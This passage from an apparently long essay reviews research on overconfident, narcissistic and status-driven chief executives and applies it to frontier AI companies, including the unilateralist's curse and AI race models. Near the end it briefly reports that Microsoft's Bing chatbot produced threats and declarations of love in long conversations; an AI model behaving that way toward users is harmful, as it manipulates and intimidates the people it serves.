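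The executives who were most overprecise at the start learned least. After a miss they widened their ranges by about 3%, compared with 24% for the best calibrated. Boutros and colleagues show that people who update their beliefs logically but start out very sure of them would behave this way, because they treat each surprise as weak evidence. These executives got a clear result every year, but a leader who underrates the chance of a rare disaster might release several models before anything suggests a mistake, and could reasonably feel that each release without an incident confirmed her judgement.

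### The challenge to the option measure

Most of the research on overconfident chief executives relies on the timing of option exercises, so its conclusions depend on whether late exercisers really are overconfident. Kaplan and colleagues note that an executive might hold options to postpone tax, because the board forbids exercise, or because she has quietly hedged the risk. To learn what late exercisers are like, they used assessments from a consulting firm that interviews candidates for management jobs for about four hours each. Of more than 2,600 candidates, 67 went on to run public companies, and nine of those were late exercisers, or "Longholders".

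These nine had scored lower than the others on listening, openness to criticism, analytical skill and sticking to commitments. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the measure does reflect overconfidence, but the evidence is thin. Nine people compared with 58 others on 28 characteristics will differ on some of them by chance. The nine also scored lower on moving fast and staying calm under pressure, where psychological research would have predicted higher scores. They scored lower on general ability too, so late exercise might mark out less capable leaders as well as overconfident ones, although the link between late exercise and investment remained after the researchers controlled for ability.

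*Does CEO's Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence?*, by Bayat, Salehnejad and Kawalek, makes a more damaging criticism. If exercising options late reveals a lasting trait, an executive who does it at one company should also do it at the next. Among 35 chief executives who had run two companies and had at least three years of data at each, 57% counted as overconfident under Holder 67 at one company but not at the other. Tossing a coin for each person at each company would have produced a switch about half the time. Among executives more generally, 258 of 635 switched.

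Executives who switched held their options at companies with plenty of cash, little debt and good growth prospects, and exercised them at weaker ones. Bayat and colleagues conclude that the decision depends considerably on the company's condition, and they reject late exercise as a measure of overconfidence.

Their criticism applies mainly to Holder 67. They could not follow Longholders the same way, because only 12 of the 1,060 executives who had changed companies had kept valuable options to the final year. They also had to estimate the terms of many options from averages, and errors in those estimates would make some executives appear to switch when they had not. Malmendier and Tate's result on acquisitions held when they compared leaders of the same company, when they controlled for past share returns, and when they replaced options with press portrayals. Late exercise of options probably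 reveals something about what leaders believe, but it is weak evidence of a fixed character.

The leaders may also have been overconfident at one company and not at the other. If success and rapid growth make people overconfident, replacing the head of a booming AI company might not help for long, because the successor would be in the same situation. This overconfidence would hardly count as a personal motive under the counterfactual test, but it would lower a leader's estimate of the danger just as much.

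### Irresponsible conduct and failed banks

A bad acquisition mostly hurts the company's own shareholders, but a bad safety decision can hurt people who never dealt with the company. *How CEO Hubris Affects Corporate Social (Ir)responsibility* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2015) combined the press measure with ratings of good and bad practices in areas such as product safety, the environment and the treatment of employees. It covered 464 chief executives at 397 American companies between 2001 and 2010.

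Companies whose leaders were in the most confident fifth had about 4.1% more irresponsible practices than those whose leaders were in the least confident fifth, and about 4.5% fewer responsible ones. These differences are small, and the first amounts to about one additional irresponsible practice for every nine companies. Tang and colleagues call the trait hubris, but they measured it by counting words like "optimistic", which captures apparent confidence but not power or contempt for correction. A measure that included those might find a larger effect.

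Their explanation is that very confident leaders think they can manage without other people's goodwill and deal with any trouble that follows. The data partly support this. The link with irresponsible conduct was stronger in large companies, which can more easily do without goodwill, and weaker in unpredictable markets, where companies need more help. There were signs that it was also weaker in competitive markets. On this evidence, competition and uncertainty in the AI industry might restrain an overconfident leader. But this works only if customers, staff and regulators can punish the company, and the victims of a misused AI model may have no connection with the company that made it.

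The effect of hubris may also depend on what other companies do. Tang, Mack and Chen (2018) found in *The differential effects of CEO narcissism and hubris on corporate social responsibility* that hubris reduced responsible conduct more at companies that were doing more of it than the peers they shared directors with. An overconfident leader may see little reason to stay ahead of those peers.

Banking before the 2008 financial crisis is a closer parallel to AI risk, because the profits came first and the losses then came all at once and spread to other people. *CEO overconfidence and financial crisis* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2016) used the options measure to compare American banks between 1994 and 2009. In normal years, banks with overconfident leaders increased their lending by about 15% a year, 4.6 percentage points more than other banks. Their property lending grew 11.4 points faster,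 and they also took on debt faster.

When the crises came, more of these loans went bad. According to a summary by Lin (2016), one of the co-authors, 10.4% of the banks with overconfident leaders failed in the crisis years, compared with 4.2% of the others, and 25.9% replaced their chief executive, compared with 15.8%. Before the crises, little in the results counted against the confident bankers, so for years their optimism would have looked like good judgement.

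The damage extended beyond the banks' own shareholders. *Bank systemic risk and CEO overconfidence*, which covers American banks from 1995 to 2014, reports that banks with overconfident leaders contributed more to the risk of the whole financial system, especially in 2008 and 2009.

It is less clear that the leaders themselves were the cause. Banks that had overconfident leaders before the 1998 Russian crisis tended to have them again before 2007, despite heavy losses in between. Lin takes this as evidence that some banks have an aggressive culture, which makes them more likely to hire such people. If so, these banks might have made risky loans under other leaders too. The result also depends on how one measures confidence. Silipo, Verga and Hlebik (2017) inferred it from how much money banks set aside for bad loans, and found that moderately confident banks increased their risks more before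 2007 than overconfident ones, and then lost the most.

### Overconfident leaders and innovation

Overconfidence also has advantages, which are probably largest in industries like AI. Using the option measure, Alberto Galasso and Timothy Simcoe (2011) linked overconfident chief executives to more innovation. According to Bayat and colleagues' summary, David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh (2012) found that such leaders are better at exploiting innovative opportunities for growth. This fits Goel and Thakor's argument that moderate overconfidence offsets an executive's reluctance to take risks.

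However, the findings depend on the same disputed measure. Bayat and colleagues found that executives hold on to their options when their company has good growth prospects. Innovative companies tend to have such prospects, so part of the link could arise because innovation leads executives to exercise their options late.

If overconfidence does cause innovation, the same overconfident leader could be very useful when choosing what to research and dangerous when deciding what to release. Investors who back ten unlikely research projects may do well if one succeeds, and they bear most of the cost of the nine that fail. Successful releases can't make up for an error about safety if a single failure causes enormous harm to other people. An overconfident leader could also be bold in funding unproven safety research that a more cautious manager might consider too speculative.

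### When the most optimistic company decides

If several companies can each release something dangerous, the release happens as soon as one leader thinks it is safe enough, so the most optimistic leader decides for everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

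In the model, $N$ companies each judge a release whose true value to the world is $V$. Each company's estimate is $V$ plus a random error, and it goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If $F(x)$ is the probability that an error is below $x$, the probability that at least one company goes ahead is

$$P = 1 - F(-V)^N.$$

Suppose five companies are judging a release with a true value of −1, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A company goes ahead only if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. Each company therefore holds back 84.1% of the time. All five hold back 42% of the time (0.841⁵), so at least one goes ahead 58% of the time.

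None of these companies is overconfident, since their errors average zero, and each alone would make the right decision five times out of six. But the most optimistic of five such estimates is on average 1.16 above the truth, which is enough to make a release worth −1 look slightly beneficial.

Overconfidence makes the problem worse. If all five companies overrate the value of the release by 0.5, each goes ahead 31% of the time, and at least one does so 84% of the time:

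| Companies that overrate the release by 0.5 | Chance that at least one of the five goes ahead |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| One | 65% |
| All five | 84% |

Replacing a single overconfident leader would therefore lower the chance of a release only a little in this example, from 65% to 58%. It would help more if that leader were badly mistaken. Someone who overrated the release by 1 would go ahead half the time, and the chance of a release would be 75%.

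A company can protect against the curse by requiring more than a positive estimate before it releases a system. Its leader should ask what the release is probably worth if every other company has considered it and decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions about how good such initiatives usually are, each of four companies should wait until its estimate is above 1. If five unbiased companies used that threshold, the chance that one of them would release the harmful system would fall from 58% to 11%. A release with a true value of +1 would still happen 97% of the time, so little benefit would be lost in this case. But to use the threshold, a leader has to accept that her own estimate could easily be wrong by 1 or more. An overprecise leader would not accept this and would see the other companies' hesitation as their mistake.

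Frontier AI companies differ from the companies in the model in several ways, and the differences do not all point in the same direction:

- **Shared information.** The companies read the same research, use similar tests and hire from each other, so their errors are probably not independent. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance of a harmful release would be 16%, the same as for one company. But people who share information may also share a bias, and then a second opinion from a rival is worth less than it appears.
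- **Private gains.** Everyone in the model wants only what is best for the world. Real leaders also count the company's profit and sometimes a personal payoff, which makes a release more likely than the model implies.
- **Different products.** The model assumes that the value of the release is the same whoever makes it. In reality, one company may have better safeguards than another, and a leader who goes ahead alone may know something about her own system that her rivals do not.
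- **Timing.** Companies can watch each other. A leader who sees that nobody else has released a comparable model could take it as a warning. After the first release, though, the others may feel that holding back no longer prevents much harm.
- **Reversibility.** Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is milder when people can undo the action. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, at least if it notices the harm in time. It can't take back a model that others have downloaded.

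The model also quantifies Carlsmith's point that the danger grows with the number of companies able to build such systems. With the same unbiased errors, at least one of ten companies would release the harmful system 82% of the time, compared with 58% for five companies.

The curse can also prevent a good decision that needs everyone's consent. Suppose the same five companies are considering a joint pause in development that has a true value of +1 and requires all of them to agree. If their errors are unbiased and independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one company will wrongly judge the pause to be harmful and block it.

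## Narcissism and the taste for bold, visible moves

A leader who needs admiration may choose a risky course even when she judges the odds correctly, because people will notice it. Her personal payoff, the $S$ in the decision rule $M + S > pL$, then depends on who is watching. A simple version is

$$S = nA,$$

where $n$ is the leader's need for admiration and $A$ is the admiring attention she expects the move to attract.

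The earlier model had a gain of 1 for the company and an expected loss of 2. A leader whose need for admiration is 0.5 expects little attention for the release, say 0.5. Her total gain is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, which is less than the expected loss, so she holds the model back. Then the press becomes excited about this kind of model, and the attention she expects rises to 3. Her total gain is now 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, so she releases it, although neither the model nor her estimate of the danger has changed. The overconfident leader in the earlier table would have released it both times.

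She may also pass over a safer option. Suppose a trial with a few hundred users would bring the company 0.3 at an expected loss of 0.1, for a net gain of 0.2, but nobody would write about it. The public launch is worth −1 without applause and 0.5 with it, so she prefers the launch.

If this account is right, a narcissistic chief executive's decisions should change with the size of her audience, which researchers can test. Her decisions need not become more dangerous. Researchers have found that narcissistic chief executives invest in corporate social responsibility, which also attracts praise, although *How Institutional Context Affects Narcissistic CEOs’ CSR Activities* (2025) describes the results as "not straightforward".

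### Photographs, pronouns and pay

Since chief executives rarely fill in personality questionnaires, Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick (2007), in *It's All About Me*, looked for signs of narcissism in public documents. They scored 111 heads of American computer hardware and software companies on five indicators:

- the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, from four points for a picture of her alone that fills more than half a page to one point for no picture
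- how often the company's press releases mention her by name
- how often she says "I", "me" or "my" in interviews
- her cash pay, divided by that of the second-highest-paid executive
- her other pay, such as shares and options, divided in the same way

The narcissism index is the average of these five measures, after putting them on a common scale. It rests on the assumption that chief executives have a good deal of control over all five, which Chatterjee and Hambrick checked by interviewing communications and pay consultants.

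According to the American Management Association, companies whose leaders scored higher on narcissism changed strategy more often, made more and bigger acquisitions, and had more volatile profits. They had more extreme highs and lows than their industry, but on average they performed no better or worse than companies with less narcissistic leaders.

### Praise and poor results

Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011), in *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking*, studied what prompts narcissistic chief executives to take risks. They followed 152 heads of hardware and software companies from 1992 to 2006 and measured risk-taking by total spending on research, equipment and acquisitions. Chief executives generally spent more after good years than after bad ones. The more narcissistic ones responded less to their results and more to favourable press coverage.

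A separate sample of 131 large acquisitions between 2001 and 2008 gives a clearer idea of the size of the effect. Buyers almost always pay more than the target's market price, and a bigger premium is harder to earn back. This is how the average premium varied with press coverage in the year before the deal:

| Buyer's chief executive | No press praise | One highly favourable article |
|---|---|---|
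| Less narcissistic | 28% | 35% |
| Highly narcissistic | 29% | 43% |

For a target with a market value of $1 billion, one glowing article was associated with about $140 million in extra premium from a highly narcissistic buyer and about $70 million from a less narcissistic one. Without praise, the two kinds of buyer paid almost the same.

Narcissism alone had no significant link with risk-taking in either sample, and Chatterjee and Hambrick see little evidence that narcissists generally take extreme risks. This fits the multiplicative formula above, in which the need for admiration has no effect without an audience.

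The muted response to poor results is less certain, because it did not appear in the acquisitions. If it is real and extends to safety, a narcissistic leader might shrug off a near miss that would make someone else more cautious. Chatterjee and Hambrick could not test the response to public criticism, since fewer than 2% of the yearly press scores were negative. They suggest that narcissistic leaders might respond to critics with a dramatic gamble. This matters for AI companies, which receive plenty of criticism as well as praise.

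### Drug companies and biotechnology

From 1980 onwards, biotechnology threatened to make much of the established drug companies' knowledge obsolete. Their leaders had to decide how far to commit to an exciting but expensive and unproven technology. In *CEO Narcissism, Audience Engagement, and Organizational Adoption of Technological Discontinuities* (2013), Gerstner, Koenig and colleagues studied 72 chief executives of 33 American drug companies between 1980 and 2008. They recorded each company's acquisitions, alliances and internal research projects in biotechnology, and scored the leaders on a version of the narcissism index. They also tracked changes over the years in how noteworthy and provocative the press considered biotechnology.

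Companies with particularly narcissistic leaders were more than twice as likely to start biotechnology initiatives, according to the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, where two of the researchers worked. The Conference Board (2013) reports that highly narcissistic leaders were nearly three times as likely to act as leaders with very little narcissism when media interest was high, but no more likely when it was low.

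The dependence on media interest is the most informative finding. Pennsylvania State University's summary, *Research finds narcissistic CEOs more likely to adopt disruptive technologies* (2013), gives three reasons why narcissists might favour such technologies: they feel superior and so take big risks with confidence, they are restless, and they want attention. Feeling superior is close to overconfidence, so a higher rate of adoption would not by itself show that the leaders wanted applause. But a leader who simply overrated her ability to manage biotechnology should also have adopted it in years when the media paid it little attention.

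Another explanation is that the press wrote more about biotechnology when it became more promising, and that these leaders were quick to see the opportunity. But the less narcissistic leaders had access to the same news and did not respond the same way.

The analysis also included a separate term for each company, so it largely compared different leaders of the same company. This comes fairly close to the counterfactual test. But there were only about two chief executives per company, which limited the comparison, and a board that already wanted biotechnology may have hired a showy leader to pursue it. In 2015 Gerstner and colleagues published a correction because they had included variables that duplicated one another and had cited the wrong source for their method of accounting for the possibility that narcissists are drawn to certain companies. The main results held when they reran the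 analysis.

If the finding extends to AI, its conditions are met, because the public follows frontier AI companies closely and sees their products as both exciting and dangerous. A leader who craves admiration would be drawn to a striking launch, and perhaps to a safety project that makes headlines, but would have less reason to fund months of routine testing that nobody outside the company hears about.

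But a drug company that rushed into biotechnology still had to satisfy regulators before it could sell a new medicine, so a bold investment did not directly expose patients to danger. Gerstner and colleagues also see benefits in narcissistic leadership, which can overcome inertia in an established company and may save it if the new technology is better.

### New products and product-harm crises

The evidence closest to a safety decision concerns product-harm crises, in which a product turns out to be defective or dangerous. Kashmiri, Nicol and Arora (2017), in *Me, Myself, and I*, studied 395 listed American companies in many industries between 2006 and 2010, and measured leaders' narcissism by the photograph, press-release and pay indicators. Companies with more narcissistic leaders introduced more new products, and a larger share of these were radical innovations. These companies were also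 more likely to have a product-harm crisis.

Competitive aggressiveness, a readiness to attack rivals forcefully and often, partly explained both links. The link with crises was weaker at companies whose marketing department had more power in the top management team, apparently because those companies paid more attention to customers. This suggests that other executives can offset a leader's narcissism, at least where customers' interests are concerned. But people harmed by a misused AI model may not be customers, so a marketing department would have less reason to speak for them.

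It is unclear how many of the extra crises came from carelessness. A company that launches twelve products a year, each with a 5% chance of a crisis, should expect 0.6 crises a year, while one that takes the same care over ten products should expect 0.5. If the extra crises came from launching more products, the remedy might be fewer launches rather than more testing per launch.

Kashmiri and colleagues gave each leader a single narcissism score for the whole period and compared companies with each other. The link they found could therefore reflect a preference for flamboyant leaders at companies that already launched a lot of products. The sample included only chief executives appointed between 2003 and 2005 who were still in the job in 2010. This excluded any who had lost their jobs over a crisis, so the true link could be stronger than the measured one.

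None of this research measured decisions to release or restrict an AI model. The product-harm results make it plausible that a narcissistic leader of a frontier AI company would launch more often and with more accidents, but they cannot be used to estimate how many more.

### Banks before and after the crash

Buyl, Boone and Wade (2019), in *CEO Narcissism, Risk-Taking, and Resilience*, followed 92 chief executives of American commercial banks from 2006 to 2014. Before the crash of September 2008, banks with more narcissistic leaders had riskier policies, including heavier investment in high-risk derivatives and mortgage-backed securities. The link was stronger at banks that paid their leaders in stock options. A gamble that neither stock options nor the prospect of admiration would justify alone can become attractive when a leader has both.

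The banks with more narcissistic leaders suffered more from the crash and had more trouble recovering. Tilburg University says government bailout money then softened the damage, and argues that taxpayers in effect paid for these leaders' risky strategies. Outsiders also bore part of the cost in the case of the overconfident bankers.

Chief executives need their board's approval for large risks, and Christopher Tuggle and colleagues studied how narcissistic leaders get it. *Narcissistic executives often take riskier moves* (Berger, 2024) describes their study of about two decades of board-meeting transcripts from 88 public companies with 197 chief executives. Boards with more narcissistic chief executives discussed risk in a more positive tone, especially when the chief executive also chaired the board, and the companies then put more resources into risky strategies. A chair can decide how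 long the board spends on a risk and which experts it hears. But a positive tone may also reflect good prospects, which would justify the extra spending.

### Mixed results and a doubtful index

The wider literature is less consistent than these studies suggest. In *Making CEO Narcissism Research Great* (2020), Cragun, Olsen and Wright reviewed the research and pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis. They identified five methods of measuring narcissism in chief executives. Of 42 articles, 23 used the narcissism index or a variant of it. Kraft (2022), in *The Double-Edged Sword of CEO Narcissism*, proposes that narcissism may help a company's performance through innovation.

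Another meta-analysis, *Narcissism and Leadership*, found that narcissistic people are more likely to become leaders but are neither better nor worse at leading. Their extraversion explains why they rise. Leaders of AI companies might therefore be more narcissistic than most people simply because they are leaders.

Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure narcissism. Pavlína Honsová, a psychologist and co-author of a more recent meta-analysis described by the Prague University of Economics and Business, criticises researchers for inferring narcissism from the size of a leader's signature or the space a leader occupies in an annual report. Even studies that use the narcissism index have reached inconsistent conclusions.

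Chatterjee and Hambrick had some evidence that their index captures personality. Executives who moved between companies kept similar scores, while successive leaders of the same company often had very different ones. That would be surprising if the photographs reflected only company custom. They also asked experienced technology analysts to rate about 40 of the executives for narcissism, and the ratings correlated with the index at 0.82. But the analysts worked from a very short definition and may have formed their opinions from the same publicity that the index counts.

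Researchers have also changed the indicators they use to measure narcissism. Chatterjee and Hambrick dropped pronouns in 2011 because interviews with executives had become more scripted. In the bank study, relative pay was unrelated or negatively related to the other indicators, so Buyl and colleagues left it out and used pronouns, photographs, the length of the leader's biography and the number of signatures. Two leaders with the same narcissism score in different studies may therefore have little in common.

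A more direct check is to compare the index with the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, the standard questionnaire. In an online simulation, 601 people played the head of a large American company. They chose a photograph for the annual report, picked quotations for press releases and set their own pay, then filled in the questionnaire. The index and the questionnaire correlated at only 0.26. Among 97 managing directors and chief executives in Germany, mostly from small and medium-sized companies, the correlation was 0.15, too low to distinguish from zero. Both figures are far below 0.82, although people in a simulation may behave differently from the head of a real company.

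The simulation also varied the company's profits. The online participants, mostly Americans, scored higher on the index after a good year, while the German managers scored higher after a bad one. So profits can change a person's score even when their personality hasn't changed, and the size of the company seems to matter too.

If the index were merely imprecise, the true effects of narcissism would probably be larger than the measured ones. The influence of profits and size is a more serious problem, because it can create a link where none exists. For example, an innovative company has more reason to put its leader in press releases, which will make her look narcissistic and her narcissism appear to have caused the innovation. Chatterjee and Hambrick scored leaders in their second and third years and looked only at later decisions, but this doesn't solve the problem if the company was innovative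 all along.

Newer methods avoid some of these difficulties. Psychologists have rated executives from videos of interviews, and employees have rated their own chief executives. *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (2024) uses executives' LinkedIn profiles, although staff can write those too.

### Why the index cannot diagnose a named person

An index can be accurate enough to show an average difference between groups and still be very unreliable for judging an individual. Suppose a researcher scores 1,000 executives on the index and picks the 100 with the highest scores. If the index's correlation with the questionnaire is 0.26 and both measures follow a normal distribution, only about 20 of those 100 would also be among the 100 highest on the questionnaire, compared with about 10 if the researcher picked names at random. Even with a correlation of 0.82, about 42 of the 100 would be wrongly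 chosen.

A high score on a narcissism questionnaire is not a diagnosis. Evidence of narcissism in leaders of AI companies is also poor. A privately held company does not have to publish an annual report or its executives' pay. A founder may appear alone in photographs because journalists asked for the founder, or speak for the company in every press release because the communications staff think it works.

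Even with a correct score, we could say little about why a leader made a particular decision. In the sample of acquisitions, highly narcissistic chief executives whom the press had not praised paid an average premium of 29%, only one percentage point more than the others.

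## Status and rivalry between leaders

A leader can rise in status only if someone else falls, and even if every company works twice as hard, only one can be first. Economists call goods like status positional goods.

### Why a race for rank can continue without money

Suppose that two leaders each choose between a careful schedule and a rushed one, and that neither stands to make any money. Coming first is worth 1 to each of them and coming second is worth 0. If they choose the same schedule, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one rushes, that one wins. Rushing is also dangerous, and a leader who rushes counts the danger as a cost of 0.2. A leader's expected payoffs are then:

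| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is careful | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leader rushes | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Each leader does 0.3 better by rushing, whatever the rival does. Both therefore rush and end up with 0.3 each. If both had been careful, they would have had the same chance of winning and ended up with 0.5 each. They would stop rushing only if they counted the danger as a loss of more than 0.5.

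When two companies compete for profit, a growing market can make both better off, or one can pay the other to slow down. Neither solution works well when their leaders compete for rank, because only one can be first, and a leader who is already very rich may not want to sell that position. But leaders can also compete to be the safest, and the nuclear industry has used peer rankings to improve safety.

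### Award winners and the leaders who lost out

Business awards are useful for studying rank because a magazine award can change a chief executive's standing overnight while the company stays the same. In *Superstar CEOs* (2009), Malmendier and Tate followed American chief executives who won prestigious national awards. Winners have usually just had a very good run, so some decline is likely even without an award. Malmendier and Tate therefore estimated each chief executive's chance of winning from features of the company and the person, then compared each winner with the non-winner whose chance was closest (their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2009).

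After leaders won awards, shares in their companies did worse than both the market and the matched group, by more than regression to the mean would explain. The winners also received more pay and spent more time on outside activities, such as writing books and sitting on other companies' boards. These effects were strongest at companies with weak governance. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Superstar CEO Curse*, leaders with more awards also more often used accounting choices to make profits look better (earnings management).

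The awards may not have caused any of this. Malmendier said, with some irony, that the magazines "could simply be good at picking people who are going to underperform". A charismatic executive, for example, might attract both journalists and distractions, and charisma is hard to include in a matching formula.

For AI companies, the losers' behaviour may matter more than the winner's, since a race has one winner and several losers. Shi, Zhang and Hoskisson (2017), in *Ripple Effects of CEO Awards*, found that chief executives of S&P 1,500 companies made more acquisitions after a competitor won an award than before. The increase was larger among those who had been likely to win themselves, and the stock market reacted less favourably to the later deals. According to Rice Business, the effect was especially strong for executives who missed out on the award from *Businessweek*, the magazine with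 the highest circulation.

A chief executive who buys another company after losing an award to a competitor may be acting out of wounded pride, since the competitor's award doesn't make the acquisition any more profitable. She may also be trying to keep her job. *Getting a sunburn from reflected glory*, which covers 857 listed American companies between 2006 and 2015, reports that boards were more likely to dismiss chief executives without an award when competitors' chief executives had won one. The threat of dismissal would put pressure on anyone in her position.

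Ammann, Horsch and Oesch (2016), in *Competing with Superstars*, found that after a chief executive won an award, competitors took more risk but also innovated more, earned better operating results and did well on the stock market. The stock market gains were larger for competitors near the winner and for those whose leaders had not won an award, and smaller for those whose leaders were well protected from dismissal. The effect of distance suggests that personal comparison matters, because leaders in the same city are more likely to meet. The effect of job protection suggests that fear of dismissal matters too.

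If leaders reacted to a rival's success only because they feared dismissal, founders who control their companies would hardly react, since nobody can dismiss them. None of these studies tests this directly, but they make it likely that leaders take more risk after losing rank, whatever the reason, and that this sometimes benefits shareholders. People outside the company would also be exposed to the risk but would not receive that benefit.

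### How envy can spread through an industry

Mergers come in waves, and the usual explanation is a change that affects many companies at once, such as deregulation or a rise in share prices. Goel and Thakor, in *Do Envious CEOs Cause Merger Waves?* (2010), showed that a wave could also start from one merger that made sense for only one company. Chief executives of larger companies earn more, so the merger raises the pay of the acquiring company's chief executive. Other chief executives become envious and accept deals that they would otherwise have rejected, and each new deal increases the envy of those who have not yet made one.

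For example, suppose that any acquisition raises a chief executive's pay by 0.2, and that she suffers one unit of envy for every unit by which her peers' average pay exceeds her own. A bad deal would personally harm one executive by 0.28 and another by 0.35. Without envy, both refuse. Once half their peers have made deals, their peers' average pay is 0.1 above their own, so a deal is worth 0.2 in pay and 0.1 in relief from envy. The first executive now goes ahead. The second waits until more than three quarters of her peers have made deals, when the gap exceeds 0.15 and a deal is worth more than 0.35.

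Goel and Thakor's model predicts that early deals in a merger wave will involve smaller targets, earn higher returns for the buyer's shareholders and bring larger pay rises for its executives than later deals. They found all three patterns in real mergers. The fall in returns is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because companies may simply make the best deals first.

Model releases could follow the same pattern. One company might have a good reason to release early, such as unusually strong safeguards, and the fame its leader gains could then tempt leaders of companies with weaker safeguards to do the same. If so, the success of the first release would be a poor basis for judging the later ones.

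### The race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes rivalry in its model of AI development. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works safely with probability equal to the winning team's $s$, and otherwise causes a disaster.

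A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let $D$ be the lead of the stronger one. The weaker team can overtake only by choosing a level of safety below $s_1 - D$, where $s_1$ is the stronger team's safety. If it does so by the smallest possible margin, it wins with a safety level of almost $s_1 - D$, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it expects $(1-e)s_1$. It is therefore content to stay behind when

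$$(1-e)s_1 \ge s_1 - D, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad s_1 \le \frac{D}{e}.$$

The stronger team wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the other to overtake, so it chooses

$$s_1 = \min\left(1, \frac{D}{e}\right),$$

which is the result Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.2, the outcome depends heavily on enmity:

| Enmity $e$ | Stronger team's safety | Chance of disaster |
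|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the middle row, the weaker team could overtake by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2. Staying behind also gives it 0.2 (half of 0.4), so it has no reason to overtake. Reducing enmity below 0.2 has no further effect, because the stronger team is already completely safe.

The 60% figure is the most favourable the model allows. The losing team's safety level never affects the outcome, so that team can choose any level, and a very low one pushes the stronger team's level down too. At an enmity of 0.5, the stronger team's safety could settle anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues have in mind teams that start out careful and undercut each other gradually, and those teams would stop at 0.4.

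The enmity in $D/e$ is that of the team that is behind. The stronger team's enmity does not enter the expression, provided it would rather win than lose. Replacing a spiteful leader could therefore improve safety a lot if their team is in second place, but might not improve it at all if their team is in front. This complicates the counterfactual test, because a leader's hostility may mainly affect what a rival does.

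Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over possible leads. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, their formula gives a 42% chance of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 0.5. With five teams, the chance rises to 67% because the two strongest are likely to be closer in capability.

In this model, better information increases the risk. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 would both choose complete safety if they knew neither team's capability, because neither could tell whether a small cut in safety would put it ahead. Once they can see the gap in capability, the weaker team knows exactly how much safety it must cut to get ahead. Public rankings of AI models might do some harm by revealing this gap.

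Racing leaves even sworn enemies worse off than if both could commit to safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for the payoff a team should expect before it knows its own capability. For two teams with an enmity of 1, that payoff is half the average level of safety, or about 0.17. If both teams could commit to complete safety, each would expect 0.5. A windfall clause, under which companies promise to share extreme profits, would make losing less painful, but it would reduce only the part of enmity that comes from money. A leader who wants to be first or fears what the rival will do with the technology would have almost as much reason to race as before.

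### What the result depends on

The size of the danger depends on the strong assumptions that the race has a single finish line, that only the winner's system affects the world, and that each unit of safety reduces speed by a full unit. In practice, some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, and in those cases a company need not choose between safety and speed.

Enmity is also relative to how bad a team thinks a disaster would be. If a leader feels that losing to a rival would be a tenth as bad as a disaster, her enmity is 0.1. If she were behind by 0.2, the stronger team could be completely safe. Wounded pride would have to be extreme to matter at that distance, but not in a very close race. With a lead of 0.02, the same enmity of 0.1 leaves the stronger team with a safety level of only 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster.

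The model leaves out overconfidence, because its teams know how much danger they create. It also excludes enmity levels above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the team that is behind in a race matters most. In the experiment, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but built up a risk to the participant of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The data did not support the expected difference between these groups, or an effect of participants' general attitude to risk. The analysis instead links unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. The participants were not executives and risked only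 their own payoffs, so people who endanger strangers might behave differently. Since faster progress also paid more, the experiment can't show whether participants feared losing rank or losing money.

Newer models are also a reason to qualify the advice to keep capabilities secret. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The companies keep racing if the risk is low and stop if it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, presumably because neither company can check that the other has slowed down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams make one choice and never have to keep an agreement. Knowing more about each other probably helps AI companies that are trying to keep one.

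### Rivalry among the leaders of AI companies

Rivalry between AI leaders was already public in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot based on an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *The Verge* that he hoped Google would respond and said, "I want people to know that we made them dance." This sounds like status competition, but Microsoft also estimated that every percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited the length of conversations because the chatbot had produced threats and declarations of love in long ones. Nadella's remark is not evidence that Microsoft launched too early because it wanted to embarrass Google.

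Kevin Roose, a journalist who received one of those declarations, has since written a history of the race, *The AGI Chronicles* (2026). In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, Cowen (2026) considers the book's major theme to be the rivalry between Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI.

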